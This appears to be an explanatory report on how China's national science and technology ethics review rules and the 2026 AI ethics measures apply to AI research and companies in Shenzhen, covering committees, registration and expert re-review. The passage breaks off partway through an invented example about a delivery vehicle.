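# Science and technology ethics review in Shenzhen and its reach into AI work

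## The national rules and who applies them in Shenzhen

Ethics review checks whether a research project could harm its participants, laboratory animals or the public. In China, an ethics committee carries out the review, usually one inside the organisation doing the research. The committee examines the project before work starts and at intervals while it runs, and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse it. Since December 2023, national rules have required such review across science and technology, including AI.

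Shenzhen is a city in Guangdong province, next to Hong Kong, where Huawei, Tencent and many smaller technology companies have their headquarters. Several city departments apply the national rules there. The main one is the Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau (深圳市科技创新局, below "the Bureau"), which funds research with city money and runs the office that coordinates ethics governance. The central government imposes the duty to review, but the city can decide which department supervises whom and what it asks of the researchers it funds.

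### Four documents in four years

The national rules begin with a policy paper, a set of Opinions from the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet. The state news agency Xinhua published it on 20 March 2022, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation, *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). It defines science and technology ethics as the "value concepts and behavioral norms" that people must follow in research and development. The two offices admitted that China's institutions for governing these ethics were incomplete and that some fields lagged behind others. They gave the main responsibility to the universities, institutes, hospitals and companies that do the research. Local governments and sector departments supervise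 these organisations, and a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, whose secretariat the Ministry of Science and Technology runs, guides the whole system. Shenzhen later built its own system on much the same pattern.

The Measures for Ethical Review of Science and Technology (Trial), or the 2023 Measures, introduced detailed review procedures. The Ministry of Science and Technology issued them with nine other bodies, including the education and industry ministries and the science commission of the Central Military Commission. The Chinese text, the ministry's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), is dated 7 September 2023 and took effect on 1 December. According to its notice page, the ministry did not publish the Measures until 8 October, which left organisations less than eight weeks to prepare.

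The ministry sent its notice to provincial departments and directly to the departments of cities with separate status in national planning, including Shenzhen. But Article 52 of the rules uses "local authority" only for a department that the provincial government designates, so Shenzhen's local authority is a department in Guangdong's government, not the Bureau. This matters most for expert re-review, the second check on the riskiest work.

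On 9 November 2024 the general office of the Shenzhen government sent the 2024 city plan, *深圳市关于加强科技伦理治理的实施方案* (2024), to the districts and city departments. The plan is based on the Opinions, the 2023 Measures and a similar plan from the Guangdong government. The public text, which includes the document number (深府办函〔2024〕72号), is a repost by the Shenzhen institute of Northwest A&F University, not a page on a city government site. The plan is an instruction to officials and affects companies and universities through the departments that supervise them.

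Sources give different dates for the 2026 AI Measures, the newest of the four. The notice from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies, No. 75 of 2026, is dated 20 March, as the copy in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026) shows. The ministry made it public on 2 April, the date given in *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) by SESEC, a European standardisation project in China. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), which includes a full English translation, gives 3 April, probably because the ministry announced the measures that day through the state news agency, in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

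The difference matters in practice because Article 37 brings the measures into force on the day of issue. If that means the date on the notice, they had applied for almost two weeks before the public could read the final text. The ministry had already put the measures out for consultation on 7 August 2025, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, whose entry *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review* (2026) also uses the March date.

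The AI rules supplement the general ones, so an AI company in Shenzhen works under both. Yao (2026), in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, quotes Wei Yiming, an expert on the industry, who calls the AI rules an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework. On the make-up of committees, registration and the papers needed for re-review, the 2026 text refers back to numbered articles of the 2023 Measures. Its Article 35 does the same for anything the text leaves out.

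### Which work needs review

Article 2 of the 2023 Measures sets their scope. The first category is work on human participants, including tests, surveys, observation and any use of human biological samples or personal information. The second is work on laboratory animals. The third is much looser and covers projects that do not directly involve people or animals but, in the wording of CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*, "may pose ethical risks and challenges" to life and health, the ecological environment, public order or sustainable development. A last clause adds whatever other laws and national provisions require.

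Article 2's mention of personal information brings much AI work under review. A team that trains a recommendation model on customers' purchase records is using personal data, so its work needs review even if nobody on the team ever meets a customer. A team that builds control software for delivery drones entirely from simulated flights uses no personal data, but the looser heading applies because a drone can fall on somebody. A tool that tidies up a company's own computer code would probably fall outside Article 2.

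The organisation itself decides whether a project needs review. Under Article 9, researchers assess the project's ethical risk using a method drawn up by their own ethics committee, and the project leader applies for review only if the assessment places the work within Article 2. The rules do not involve a government official at this stage. They also do not define "public order" or "sustainable development", so a company has considerable latitude in deciding whether a new model falls within Article 2, though it risks a penalty if it starts work without a required approval.

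The 2026 AI Measures restate the looser category for AI and list human dignity first. They cover AI research, technology development and other activities within China that may pose these kinds of risk, so a commercial laboratory cannot avoid the Measures by calling its work engineering.

The national rules on committee approval bind companies in Shenzhen even where the 2024 city plan seems to require less. The plan's sentence on compulsory approval, which closely follows the 2022 Opinions, mentions only work with humans and laboratory animals. For other work, the plan calls for a risk assessment or a review. A company that read only the plan might wrongly conclude that a model trained without personal data never needs a committee's approval.

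### The Bureau

The Bureau is mainly a planning and funding department. Shenzhen Government Online's *Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau of Shenzhen Municipality* (2024) lists eleven duties, from drawing up innovation plans and distributing research money to running the work permit system for foreigners. One duty covers supervising and evaluating science and promoting research integrity, but none mentions ethics. The city posted the list three weeks after issuing the 2024 city plan. The Bureau's 2026 budget also omits ethics from its duties and its eight goals for the year. The Bureau's role in ethics governance thus seems to rest on the 2024 city plan, and perhaps on the last of the eleven duties, which covers other tasks that its superiors assign.

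No division of the Bureau has ethics in its name either. The nearest is the supervision and integrity division (科技监督和诚信建设处), one of 13 in 2026. The department has worked on research integrity for longer than on ethics. Its rules of December 2020, the Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Commission's *深圳市科研诚信管理办法（试行）*, provide for supervising grant applicants, outside service firms and expert assessors, and for investigating misconduct. Integrity and ethics differ, since a study with flawless data and honest accounts can still harm the people in it. But for a funding department, the daily work is similar, because officials check projects and look into complaints in both areas.

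The department was still called a Commission (委员会) when it issued those rules. It had become a Bureau (局) by the time of its 2024 budget, which still uses the old abbreviation in places. In 2024 it also managed the city's high-tech zone, through three divisions. By 2026 its budget document no longer listed that duty or those divisions, so the department's work is now somewhat closer to research and further from running industrial estates.

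### Who leads on what

The 2024 city plan puts a coordination mechanism, a standing arrangement between departments, at the top of Shenzhen's ethics governance. Its members set the city's priorities for ethics governance and deal with major ethical matters, guided by the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission and Guangdong's coordination mechanism. The plan also provides for an expert committee to advise the city on policy and major decisions, but does not specify its size or membership. The plan gives this committee no part in approving individual projects.

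The mechanism's office is in the Bureau and handles the daily work. This gives the Bureau an administrative role but no general power over the other departments, because under the plan whoever is in charge of a field supervises it.

| Field | Who leads |
|---|---|
| City science and technology projects | The Bureau |
| AI research | The Bureau |
| AI industry | Industry and information technology bureau |
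| Education system | Education bureau |
| Life science and medical research involving people, in health institutions | Health commission |
| The same kind of research in other institutions | The department to which the institution belongs |
| Food | Market regulation administration |
| Agriculture | Rural revitalisation and cooperation bureau |
| Financial technology | Local financial administration |

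The district governments, the Dapeng New District and the Shenzhen-Shanwei Special Cooperation Zone are each responsible for their own area and must set up their own arrangements.

Some of these rows assign responsibility by funding source, others by subject or type of institution, so they overlap. A university professor who studies AI on a city grant comes under the Bureau because of the grant and the subject, and under the education bureau because of the university. That overlap is fairly harmless. The boundary between AI research and AI industry is more awkward, because an ordinary company can do both.

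An imaginary Shenzhen firm makes a talking bedside speaker for elderly people who live alone. Its engineers train a language model and test it with fifty volunteers. This looks like AI research, so the Bureau leads. The firm then puts the speaker on sale, which looks like AI industry, so the lead passes to the industry and information technology bureau. Six months later, the engineers use customers' recorded conversations to train the next version, which goes out to every speaker already sold. This is both research and industry, but the city plan does not define either term and has no rule for mixed cases.

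The two departments' other work doesn't settle the matter. According to its accounts for 2024, the industry bureau's duties include guiding technological innovation in its sector, and its 2026 rules for AI subsidies cover computing power, data, software, products and services. The Bureau's goals for 2026 include AI agents that run on devices and an ecosystem of Chinese-made AI computing power, neither of which is pure research.

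The national rules require the speaker company to put its work through ethics review, whichever department leads. They leave open which department inspects the company and orders it to fix problems. A city research grant would partly settle this, because the Bureau is responsible for all city science projects, whatever their subject. Without a grant, the two departments would have to agree between themselves or take the case to the coordination mechanism, which is meant for major matters. The more likely risk is that each department assumes the other is supervising the company.

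The national rules now divide responsibility for AI ethics differently from Shenzhen's 2024 city plan, which came sixteen months earlier. Article 29 of the 2026 AI Measures leaves overall coordination of science ethics with the science ministry and makes the industry ministry, together with other departments, responsible for the ethics governance of AI, without treating research separately. A city that followed this division would give its industry bureau more responsibility for AI than Shenzhen's plan does.

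The central government evidently thinks coordination between city departments still needs improvement. SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) describes a national trial, scheduled from 1 June to 30 November 2026, for which each province was to nominate one or two cities. One of the trial's tasks was to improve how city departments work together on AI ethics.

The 2024 city plan set a deadline of June 2025 for completing the coordination mechanism and the arrangements of the departments and districts under it. By the same date, the supervising departments were to ensure that universities, hospitals and companies had working routines for ethics, and a committee if their research was sensitive. Most of the plan's other tasks are labelled "continuing" and have no end date.

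Every January, each member of the mechanism must send the office in the Bureau a summary of the past year's work and a plan for the new one. The office then informs the other members. Departments and districts must also include the tasks in their yearly work plans and fund them from their own budgets. The first reports to cover the June 2025 deadline were due in January 2026. These reports circulate inside the government, and the plan does not require them to be published.

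## Ethics committees, shared review bodies and registration

A government panel examines AI work only if the work is on the re-review list. For everything else that needs review, the ethics committee decides alone, and officials may never see the file. The outcome of these reviews therefore depends largely on who sits on the committee and what they ask.

### Who needs a committee

Article 4 of the 2023 Measures requires an organisation to set up an ethics committee if it works in a field such as life science, medicine or AI and its research touches "ethically sensitive areas" (科技伦理敏感领域). Other organisations may set one up if they need it. The organisation must provide its committee with staff, an office and funding, and must protect its independence.

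The Measures do not define a sensitive area. The law firm Han Kun pointed this out in *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023), the day after the text came out, and wrote that companies needed a clearer definition from regulators. The 2026 AI Measures did not provide one. Article 9 tells organisations working on AI to set up a committee in line with Article 4, so the sensitive-area condition still seems to apply. Geopolitechs reads the requirement more strictly, as covering every university, institute and company developing AI. The 2024 city plan follows the narrower reading. The difference is large for a start-up with twelve employees, because a committee needs at least seven members.

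An organisation with no committee, or with one that lacks the necessary expertise, must commission another committee in writing to do the review. People who do research without an employer must do the same. Previously, they had to attach themselves to an institution first, according to Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024) in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, an article in a Chinese medical ethics journal.

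For AI work, Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures sends these cases to a service centre and does not mention other organisations' committees. A company could argue that the 2023 Measures still allow it to use another organisation's committee, since they fill any gaps in the AI rules. The city plan also directs organisations that cannot form a committee to use another organisation's.

### Members and votes

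A committee has at least seven members, including a chair and one or more vice-chairs. The members must include scientists from the relevant field, specialists in areas such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the organisation. Terms last up to five years, and members can serve again. Under the 2026 rules, committees that review AI work should have expertise in the technology, its applications, ethics and law.

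At least five members must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must agree to a decision. Under the Measures, exactly two-thirds is enough, so a meeting of five or six needs four votes and a meeting of seven needs five.

The approval threshold depends on attendance, not committee size. If five members of a fifteen-member committee attend, four can approve a project. The national rules for medical research on people require approval from more than half of all members, which would be eight. Zhou and colleagues think the lighter rule suits organisations outside medicine, especially small ones and those with new committees.

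### From application to follow-up

The company with the talking bedside speaker, from the previous section, would first have to send its committee three documents: a project plan covering the algorithms, data sources, tests, product and intended users; a risk assessment with plans for monitoring and emergencies; and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. If any documents are missing, the committee must list all of them at once.

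The committee then has 30 calendar days from the day it accepts the application to decide. It can take longer in special cases if it sets a new deadline. Under the 2023 Measures, it can approve the project, approve it once the team has made changes, ask for changes and review it again, or refuse.

The 2026 AI Measures list three outcomes and leave out approval subject to changes. Geopolitechs' English translation gives one outcome as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text and the industry ministry's explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), both give it as a second review after modification. An AI team that has to change its plan should therefore normally expect to go back to the committee. However, the Chinese list is open-ended, so a committee might still approve a project on condition that the team makes a small correction.

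Applicants who disagree with a decision can appeal only to the body that made it. In AI cases, they have three working days to appeal, and if their grounds are good, the committee must decide again within seven working days.

Low-risk work can take a simplified route, in which the chair picks two or more members to review it without a full meeting. This route is open to AI projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, small changes to approved projects, and follow-up reviews where nothing much has changed. The reviewers can approve a project themselves, but if they disagree, have doubts or want to refuse it, the case goes to a full meeting. Public emergencies have a separate fast route, normally limited to 72 hours.

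After approval, the committee must normally review the project at least every 12 months. It checks whether the team has kept to the plan, whether the safeguards work and whether the risks have changed, and it can suspend or end the project. Between reviews, the project leader must report changes that could affect the risks. If the speaker company starts training its model on customers' recorded conversations, for example, it should tell the committee straight away. But the rules do not specify how large a change to a model has to be before it must be reported, which is awkward for companies that update their models every few weeks.

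When a joint project involves several committees, the national rules let partner organisations recognise each other's reviews. For projects with Hong Kong or Macao, the city plan requires a review under the rules of each partner's home jurisdiction before work starts, but it also calls for Shenzhen to explore a shared procedure.

### What the committee checks in AI work

Article 15(5) of the 2023 Measures covers data and algorithms. The team must follow national rules on data security and personal information when handling data, and must have a plan for identifying and managing data risks. Its algorithms, models and systems must be fair, transparent, reliable and controllable in both design and use. The committee also checks the team's risk assessment, emergency plan and protection of users' rights.

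Article 15 of the 2026 AI Measures expands this into six points.

| Point | What the committee examines |
|---|---|
| Human wellbeing | Scientific and social value; whether the benefits justify the risks |
| Fairness | Choice of training data; system design; steps against bias, discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation" |
| Control and trustworthiness | Performance in extreme conditions and under interference; users' ability to guide the system and step in; monitoring and emergency plans |
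| Transparency | Disclosure of the system's purpose, logic and risks; technical means of explaining it |
| Accountability | Logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems; staff qualifications |
| Privacy | Protection of private data at every stage, including in research on new data techniques |

"Algorithmic exploitation" refers to software that drives workers too hard, and Geopolitechs links it to ride-hailing and food delivery platforms. A committee reviewing the bedside speaker would probably ask whether it understands strong regional accents, whether users can easily stop it recording, and what it does when someone complains of chest pain.

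None of the six points includes a numerical threshold or pass mark. Each committee decides how much bias is too much, or how often a system may fail, so two Shenzhen companies could get different decisions on nearly identical products. The points also omit deliberate misuse, such as using a model for fraud or hacking, though a committee could consider it when weighing risks against benefits.

The industry ministry acknowledges that AI companies lack technical methods, complete standards and tools for ethics review. Its 2026 trial was meant to help by producing more than five standards and a database of risk cases, according to SESEC.

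### Judging one's own employer

Most members of a company's ethics committee work for the company, which also appoints them, pays for the committee and may lose money if they refuse a project. Zhou and colleagues describe committees that approved applications without proper scrutiny because researchers had to meet a funding deadline. They also found that most AI companies and institutes had no committee in 2024, and that some organisations avoided setting one up although they knew they should.

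The rules require committees to include outside members. All members must judge independently and withdraw when they have a conflict of interest. Anyone can complain to the organisation or the authorities, and members who falsify a review or abuse their position face penalties. Article 3 also requires reviews to "consciously accept supervision by relevant parties", in CSET's translation.

Outside members are the weakest safeguard on these committees. The 2023 Measures set no minimum number of them, so a committee of six employees and one outsider seems to comply. At a meeting of five, four employees can outvote a single outsider. Two outsiders could block a decision at a meeting of five, but not at one of six or seven. The AI rules may weaken outsiders' influence further, because the attendance requirement refers to a list of professional backgrounds and does not clearly require an outsider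 to attend.

Recusal helps when a member worked on the project or stands to gain from it directly. It can hardly cover the general wish to keep an employer happy, because then no employee could vote. But employees know the company's systems and can notice when a team departs from its plan. An outside reviewer that depends on paying clients also has reasons to be lenient.

### What goes on the register

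Officials rely mainly on the science ministry's registration platform for the information they need to supervise ethics review. An organisation must register its committee within 30 days of setting it up, including its members, charter and working rules. If the committee approves a project on the re-review list, the organisation has 30 days to register it, with the project plan and the results of both reviews. By 31 March each year, the organisation must report on the committee's work and any listed projects during the previous year.

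Officials can learn from the platform that a company has an ethics committee and who is on it, but not necessarily which models the committee has approved or refused, because ordinary AI projects are not registered individually.

The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China wrote the platform's manual, *国家科技伦理管理信息登记平台建设项目用户操作手册* (2023). Under its procedure, an administrator at the organisation creates a record for the committee and assigns someone to fill it in. That person enters the basic details and the members, uploads the documents and returns the record to the administrator, who checks it and submits it to the science ministry. For listed work, the researchers enter their plan, the committee adds the ethics review and expert re-review opinions, and the administrator submits the record or returns it for changes.

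The organisation therefore does its own check before submission. Supervising departments also have accounts, but the manual describes only search and viewing functions for them, not the power to approve or return an entry.

Neither the manual nor the city plan gives the Bureau a step in this process, so on paper it does not vet organisations' ethics committees. Under the plan, supervising departments are to make sure that organisations register, and for AI research these departments include the Bureau. The manual does not specify whether a city department can have a viewing account. The 2026 AI Measures require the science ministry to share AI registration data with "relevant competent departments", but define these as central government departments.

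### Shared reviewers in Shenzhen

Small companies need an outside body to review their projects, and Shenzhen's best-established shared review body is a medical one. The Shenzhen Biomedical Ethics Review Committee (深圳市生物医学伦理审查委员会) helped write the city's standard for reviewing research on people, which the health commission began drafting in July 2018, according to the standard's official explanation.

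The 2024 city plan included a regional ethics platform for life science, medicine and AI, to be built on this committee and other suitable bodies. The platform was to review projects, monitor risks, train people, do research and give advice. The Bureau shared responsibility for it with the industry bureau, the health commission and the market regulator, and the deadline was the end of 2025. There is no clear public evidence that the platform has opened or that it takes AI cases.

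The national 2026 AI Measures provide for service centres, which can review AI projects on commission, carry out expert re-reviews for the authorities, and offer training and advice. A centre cannot do both the initial review and the re-review of the same project. It needs full-time staff with the right skills and must accept government supervision. Article 11 gives local authorities and central departments the power to set up centres, so the Bureau cannot create one in Shenzhen without the backing of Guangdong or the central government.

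The national trial directed organisations without a committee to local centres of this kind. It began in provinces with a national pilot zone for AI innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Shenzhen is building such a zone, according to a district government plan, 深圳市宝安区人民政府's *宝安区关于打造人工智能创新应用集聚区的行动方案（2025—2026 年）* (2025). Guangdong is therefore within the trial's scope and Shenzhen is a natural candidate, but this does not prove that the province nominated the city.

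The trial was under way by August 2026, when the industry ministry announced that it was organising AI ethics review and services in several cities (Beijing News, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*, 2026). Service centres were still new even at national level. The ministry's research arm, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, was only preparing to open one that month (MLex, *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands*, 2026).

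### How much further medicine has got

Hospitals in Shenzhen have far more guidance on ethics review than AI companies do. The city's standard for research on people, DB4403/T 510-2024, *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查规范* (2024), took effect on 1 November 2024 and replaced a version from 2020. It applies to health institutions, and other organisations that do life science or medical research on people should use it as a reference.

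The standard covers many points that the national AI rules leave open. A committee must have an odd number of members, and each member needs a certificate of ethics training at city level or above. The institution's legal representative and the head of its research department should not chair the committee, which partly addresses the concern about employers' influence. The largest hospitals need a separate ethics office with at least one full-time secretary.

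There are also more than two dozen model forms, from the first application to the final report. Committees must inspect a study on site if, for example, the researchers seriously and repeatedly depart from the approved plan or keep missing their progress reports. A hospital that cannot review a study itself can commission a review from a hospital of at least equal grade or a city-level committee, using a model contract under which the commissioning hospital pays the fees.

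The standard exempts some medical research from ethics review. A hospital team that trains a model on fully anonymised scans might qualify if the work harms nobody and involves no sensitive personal information or commercial interests. The 2026 AI Measures have no list of exemptions, only the simplified route.

Hospitals have three months to file their ethics committees with the authority that registered the hospitals as health institutions, and they must also upload the details to a national medical research database. Zhou and colleagues warned that the science ministry's platform could make institutions register the same things twice, and they wanted the two systems connected.

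Shenzhen has begun to extend the medical work to AI. Its health commission has published an explanation of an index for evaluating the governance of medical AI. For AI in general, the 2024 city plan calls for ethics standards but sets no deadline. Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, acted sooner. In December 2024 its science bureau issued a general guide to ethics review, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, which expressly covers the management, development, supply and use of AI. A committee at a Shenzhen software company could borrow the hospitals' forms and inspection rules, but the city's standard does not even recommend that it consult them unless the company does medical research on people.

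## Expert re-review of high-risk AI work

Work on the re-review list needs approval from both an ethics committee and a panel of outside experts convened by a government department. According to Zhou and colleagues, the 2023 Measures introduced this expert re-review.

### What is on the list

Four of the seven entries on the 2023 re-review list concern biology and medicine. They cover creating new species that could greatly affect health, values or the environment; growing animals from embryos or foetuses that contain human stem cells; basic research that alters the genes of human germ cells or early embryos; and clinical research on brain implants for treating neurological or mental illness.

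The other three cover the development of:

- human-machine systems with a fairly strong influence on people's behaviour, emotions and health
- algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise the public through opinion and guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

All three are limited to research and development (研发). A Shenzhen courier company that buys finished delivery robots doesn't need re-review, though the robots' manufacturer may. It is less clear whether the courier company needs re-review if it retrains the robots' software on its own routes.

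The 2026 AI Measures have their own list, with only these three entries. The Chinese wording, which the industry ministry's explanation quotes in full, is identical to that of 2023, so the new list clarifies none of the vague terms. English versions can make the wording seem to have changed. Geopolitechs translates the influence of human-machine systems as "significant", but the Chinese (较强) is closer to "fairly strong". CSET's summary of the 2023 list mentions AI models that can "manipulate public opinion", but the Chinese verbs are neutral, so the list could cover even an honest news app.

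The science ministry publishes the 2023 list, while the industry and science ministries draw up the AI list with other departments. The ministries can amend either list without changing the other, so an AI company would have to check both.

### Human-machine systems

Shenzhen products that could fall under this entry include powered exoskeletons, artificial hands that respond to muscle signals, and headsets that read brain activity to improve sleep or concentration. It is hard to tell whether they do, mainly because neither list defines "integration" (融合), a word in the Chinese name for these systems.

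A narrow reading would cover only machines physically coupled to the user's body or nervous system. The entry would then complement the one on brain implants, which is limited to clinical research on treating illness. A broad reading would cover any case in which a person and a machine constantly respond to each other, including companion robots and some chatbots. The talking bedside speaker from the earlier sections would fall outside the entry on the narrow reading but might fall within it on the broad one, especially if its makers designed it to lift the mood of lonely people. Xinhua's report on the national trial of AI ethics review described emotional dependence as an increasingly prominent risk, which is a reason to take the broad reading seriously.

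"Fairly strong" has no defined measure either. The entry also joins behaviour, emotions and health with "and", so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a product affecting only users' emotions.

On 1 December 2026, Xinhua reported new national ethics guidance on developing intelligent robots (*我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发*, 2026). The guidance concerns many products that could need re-review, but only the ministries that publish the two lists can change them.

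### Algorithms that can mobilise opinion

Tencent's social media and video services are the obvious candidates in Shenzhen, because their algorithms help decide what a very large audience sees. Smaller companies could also fall under this entry if they develop news apps, chatbots for the general public or software that writes and posts comments automatically.

Whether the entry applies depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its developer intends. Almost any good language model can write a persuasive political message, so a literal reading would include most general chatbots. But a model can hardly mobilise the public without an audience, so a committee at a start-up with 3,000 customers could reasonably decide that its chatbot is not on the list. The committee would have to reconsider if the product became popular, but the lists don't set a number of users at which the entry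 starts to apply.

"Guiding social consciousness" is even vaguer. It could mean influencing only political beliefs, or also tastes and social attitudes, in which case a shopping app that sets fashions might qualify. The entry requires both this ability and the ability to mobilise people, so a tool that organises volunteers for a beach clean-up probably falls outside it.

### Highly autonomous decision systems

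This entry matters a great deal in Shenzhen, which makes drones, robots and vehicles. It could cover a car's driving system, a delivery drone's flight control, a surgical robot that chooses its own movements, or software that runs a chemical plant.

Neither list defines "highly autonomous" or refers to a technical scale, such as the levels used for self-driving cars. A committee could ask how many decisions the system makes without a person's approval, and whether anyone could step in before harm occurs. A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan for a doctor to check would probably not count as highly autonomous, but it probably would if it sent patients home without a doctor looking at the scan.

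The Chinese word for safety, 安全, also means security. Software that automatically disconnects computers during a cyberattack might therefore be on the list even if nobody could be physically hurt. A system that approves small loans also makes automated decisions, but it is hard to see a risk to safety or health in that setting.

### From first opinion to final decision

Under Article 5 of the 2023 Measures, an organisation's own ethics committee decides whether a project is on the list. If it decides the project is not, the panel never hears of it. Re-review takes time and may end in refusal, so a company's committee has some reason to read the entries narrowly. Starting listed work without re-review is punishable, but the entries are worded so loosely that it would be difficult to prove a committee had been wrong.

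If the project is on the list, the committee reviews it in the usual way and gives a first opinion. If the project passes, the organisation, or the lead organisation in a joint project, applies for re-review. It submits the papers the committee saw, the committee's opinion and anything else the convening department requests.

The department appoints a panel of at least five people, including respected scientists from the field and experts in areas such as ethics and law. Members of the committee that gave the first opinion cannot take part. Panel members must disclose any direct interest in the case and follow the rules on recusal. The panel chooses how to work and does not have to hold a meeting. It can ask the committee or the researchers for explanations.

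The panel mainly checks that the committee's opinion complies with the law and that the committee assessed the risks and safeguards fully and reasonably. Article 29 also requires that assessment to take account of the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science, so the panel considers more than risk. It can examine anything else it thinks necessary.

The panel must either agree or disagree, and cannot agree subject to changes. Its opinion needs the support of two-thirds of all its members, so a panel of five needs four votes. If this rule is read literally, it also applies to negative opinions, so a panel that split three to two would have no valid opinion. The Measures have no rule for breaking such a deadlock.

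The convening department must send the result within 30 calendar days of receiving the application. The 2023 Measures qualify this deadline with "generally". The 2026 AI Measures omit that word, which makes the deadline firmer for AI work, but they set no consequence for missing it.

The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The panel in effect has a veto, because the organisation cannot lawfully start listed work that has failed re-review. Neither set of measures provides for an appeal to the panel or to the department that convened it.

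After approval, the committee must normally carry out a follow-up review at least every six months, twice as often as for ordinary projects. If the risks change significantly, the project must go through both committee review and expert re-review again. In a public emergency, the 2023 Measures normally allow 72 hours for the two stages combined, and the 2026 rules normally give the committee 36 hours for its review of listed AI work.

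### Who convenes the panel

For AI work, the department that convenes the re-review depends on who owns or runs the organisation. Companies under the central government, and universities, institutes and hospitals directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant central department. All other organisations apply to the local authority. In Shenzhen, these include private companies of any size, including Huawei, and the city's own universities.

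For Shenzhen, the local authority is a department of the Guangdong government, not the Bureau. Article 33 of the 2026 AI Measures defines "local authority" as the 2023 Measures do, but specifically for AI, so Guangdong could choose one department for AI and another for the rest of science. Chongqing, by contrast, is a province-level city and can designate its own department.

The 2024 city plan does not make clear who convenes the panel. It instructs the supervising departments in Shenzhen to tighten oversight of listed work and to organise expert re-review "as prescribed" (按规定). Read alone, this seems to give the job to city departments, including the Bureau. But the national rules prescribe a provincial convener, so the phrase may mean only that the city should help companies use the provincial procedure.

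Under the published rules, a provincial department convenes the re-review panel for most Shenzhen companies. Guangdong may have delegated this task to Shenzhen. The city plan cites a provincial implementation plan on ethics governance, and both sets of national measures let the provincial department write its own detailed rules. But no known public document contains a Guangdong procedure for re-review or assigns the work to Shenzhen, so the Bureau's power to convene a panel is unproven.

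A company that sends its application to the wrong office could lose weeks, because the 30 days begin only when the convening department receives the application. It makes sense to ask both the Bureau and the province where to apply before the ethics committee finishes its review.

Shenzhen could still help with re-reviews in practice. Its plan calls for a pool of ethics experts to support reviews and supervision in the city, and a provincial panel could draw on it. Guangdong could also clarify the arrangements through a provincial AI regulation, on which it was seeking public comments in September 2026, as Chen Haimin reported in *构建人工智能发展制度框架 广东这份法规等你提意见* (2026). The national trial is also meant to connect the work of central, provincial and city governments, according to SESEC.

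### Work that can skip the panel

Article 34 of the 2023 Measures exempts listed work from re-review if the state already controls it through administrative approval or a similar measure, and makes compliance with ethics requirements a condition of the approval or part of the supervision. The officials in charge and the organisation doing the work remain responsible for preventing ethical risks.

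Article 26 of the 2026 AI Measures contains a similar exemption for AI but expressly adds registration and filing (备案). Filing means giving a regulator the details of an algorithm or service. The article mentions recommendation algorithms, generative AI services and "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for using AI to produce content such as text, voices, images and virtual people. The industry ministry says the exemption is meant to reduce the burden on companies.

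It could remove much of what the entry on mobilising opinion covers. Xie Shipo, Ren Zhengqi and Zhou Langxi of the law firm Han Kun explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) that providers of recommendation and deep synthesis services must file their algorithms if the services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". The entry on the re-review list is narrower, because it requires the ability both to mobilise people and to guide social consciousness. So nearly every recommendation or deep synthesis service in China that fits the entry should also have to file.

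Filing alone is not enough, because the regulator must also deal with ethics. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, which would satisfy this condition. The 2026 AI Measures contain no such requirement, so it would have to come from the filing rules. Those rules overlap with an ethics review. According to Xie and colleagues, providers of recommendation services may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices, and must let users turn off personalised recommendations.

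If filing satisfies Article 26, the panel will seldom examine the large public platforms, although they probably have the most influence on opinion. It would still have a role in research on models not offered to the public. For example, a Shenzhen laboratory that trained a model to test how easily it could change people's political views would have no service to file.

Apps for users abroad are another likely exception. The filing rules for recommendation and deep synthesis apply to services within China, while the 2026 AI Measures apply to development within China, and their list is not limited to Chinese public opinion. A Shenzhen company that builds a video app solely for Brazil might have nothing to file and so not be exempt.

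The timing is the least certain part. Re-review comes before development, but filing covers services that a company already provides or is about to provide. Article 26 leaves unclear whether a company can skip the panel because it intends to file later. If it cannot, the exemption mainly helps with new versions of services already on file, and most new products on the list still need re-review. The ministry wants to lighten the burden, which suggests a more generous reading, but that reading would let a company develop a product for months before any outsider looked at it.

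Robot makers may also try to use the exemption. In November 2026, 自变量机器人 (X Square Robot)'s general model for controlling robots completed Guangdong's filing for generative AI services, as Li Jiechan reported in *大湾区首家通用具身智能大模型完成备案* (2026). Article 26 is not limited to systems that influence opinion, so a robot maker could argue that such a filing replaces re-review. The argument would be weak if the regulator had checked the model's text output but not whether the robot could injure someone.

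Exempt projects still need an ethics committee's approval. They also seem to remain subject to six-month follow-up reviews and the duty to register, because both apply to all work on the list, whether or not a panel has reviewed it.

### An invented example: a delivery vehicle

Suppose a private company in Shenzhen wants to develop the driving system for a small vehicle that will deliver parcels on public roads with nobody on board. The vehicle will steer and brake by itself, while one remote operator watches ten vehicles and can stop any of them. This example, including the dates below, is imaginary.

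| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The project leader applies to the company's ethics committee |
| 3 March | The committee accepts the application and has until 2 April to decide |
| 24 March | The committee finds that the work is on the re-review list and gives a favourable first opinion |
| 31 March | The provincial department receives the application for re-review and has until 30 April to answer |
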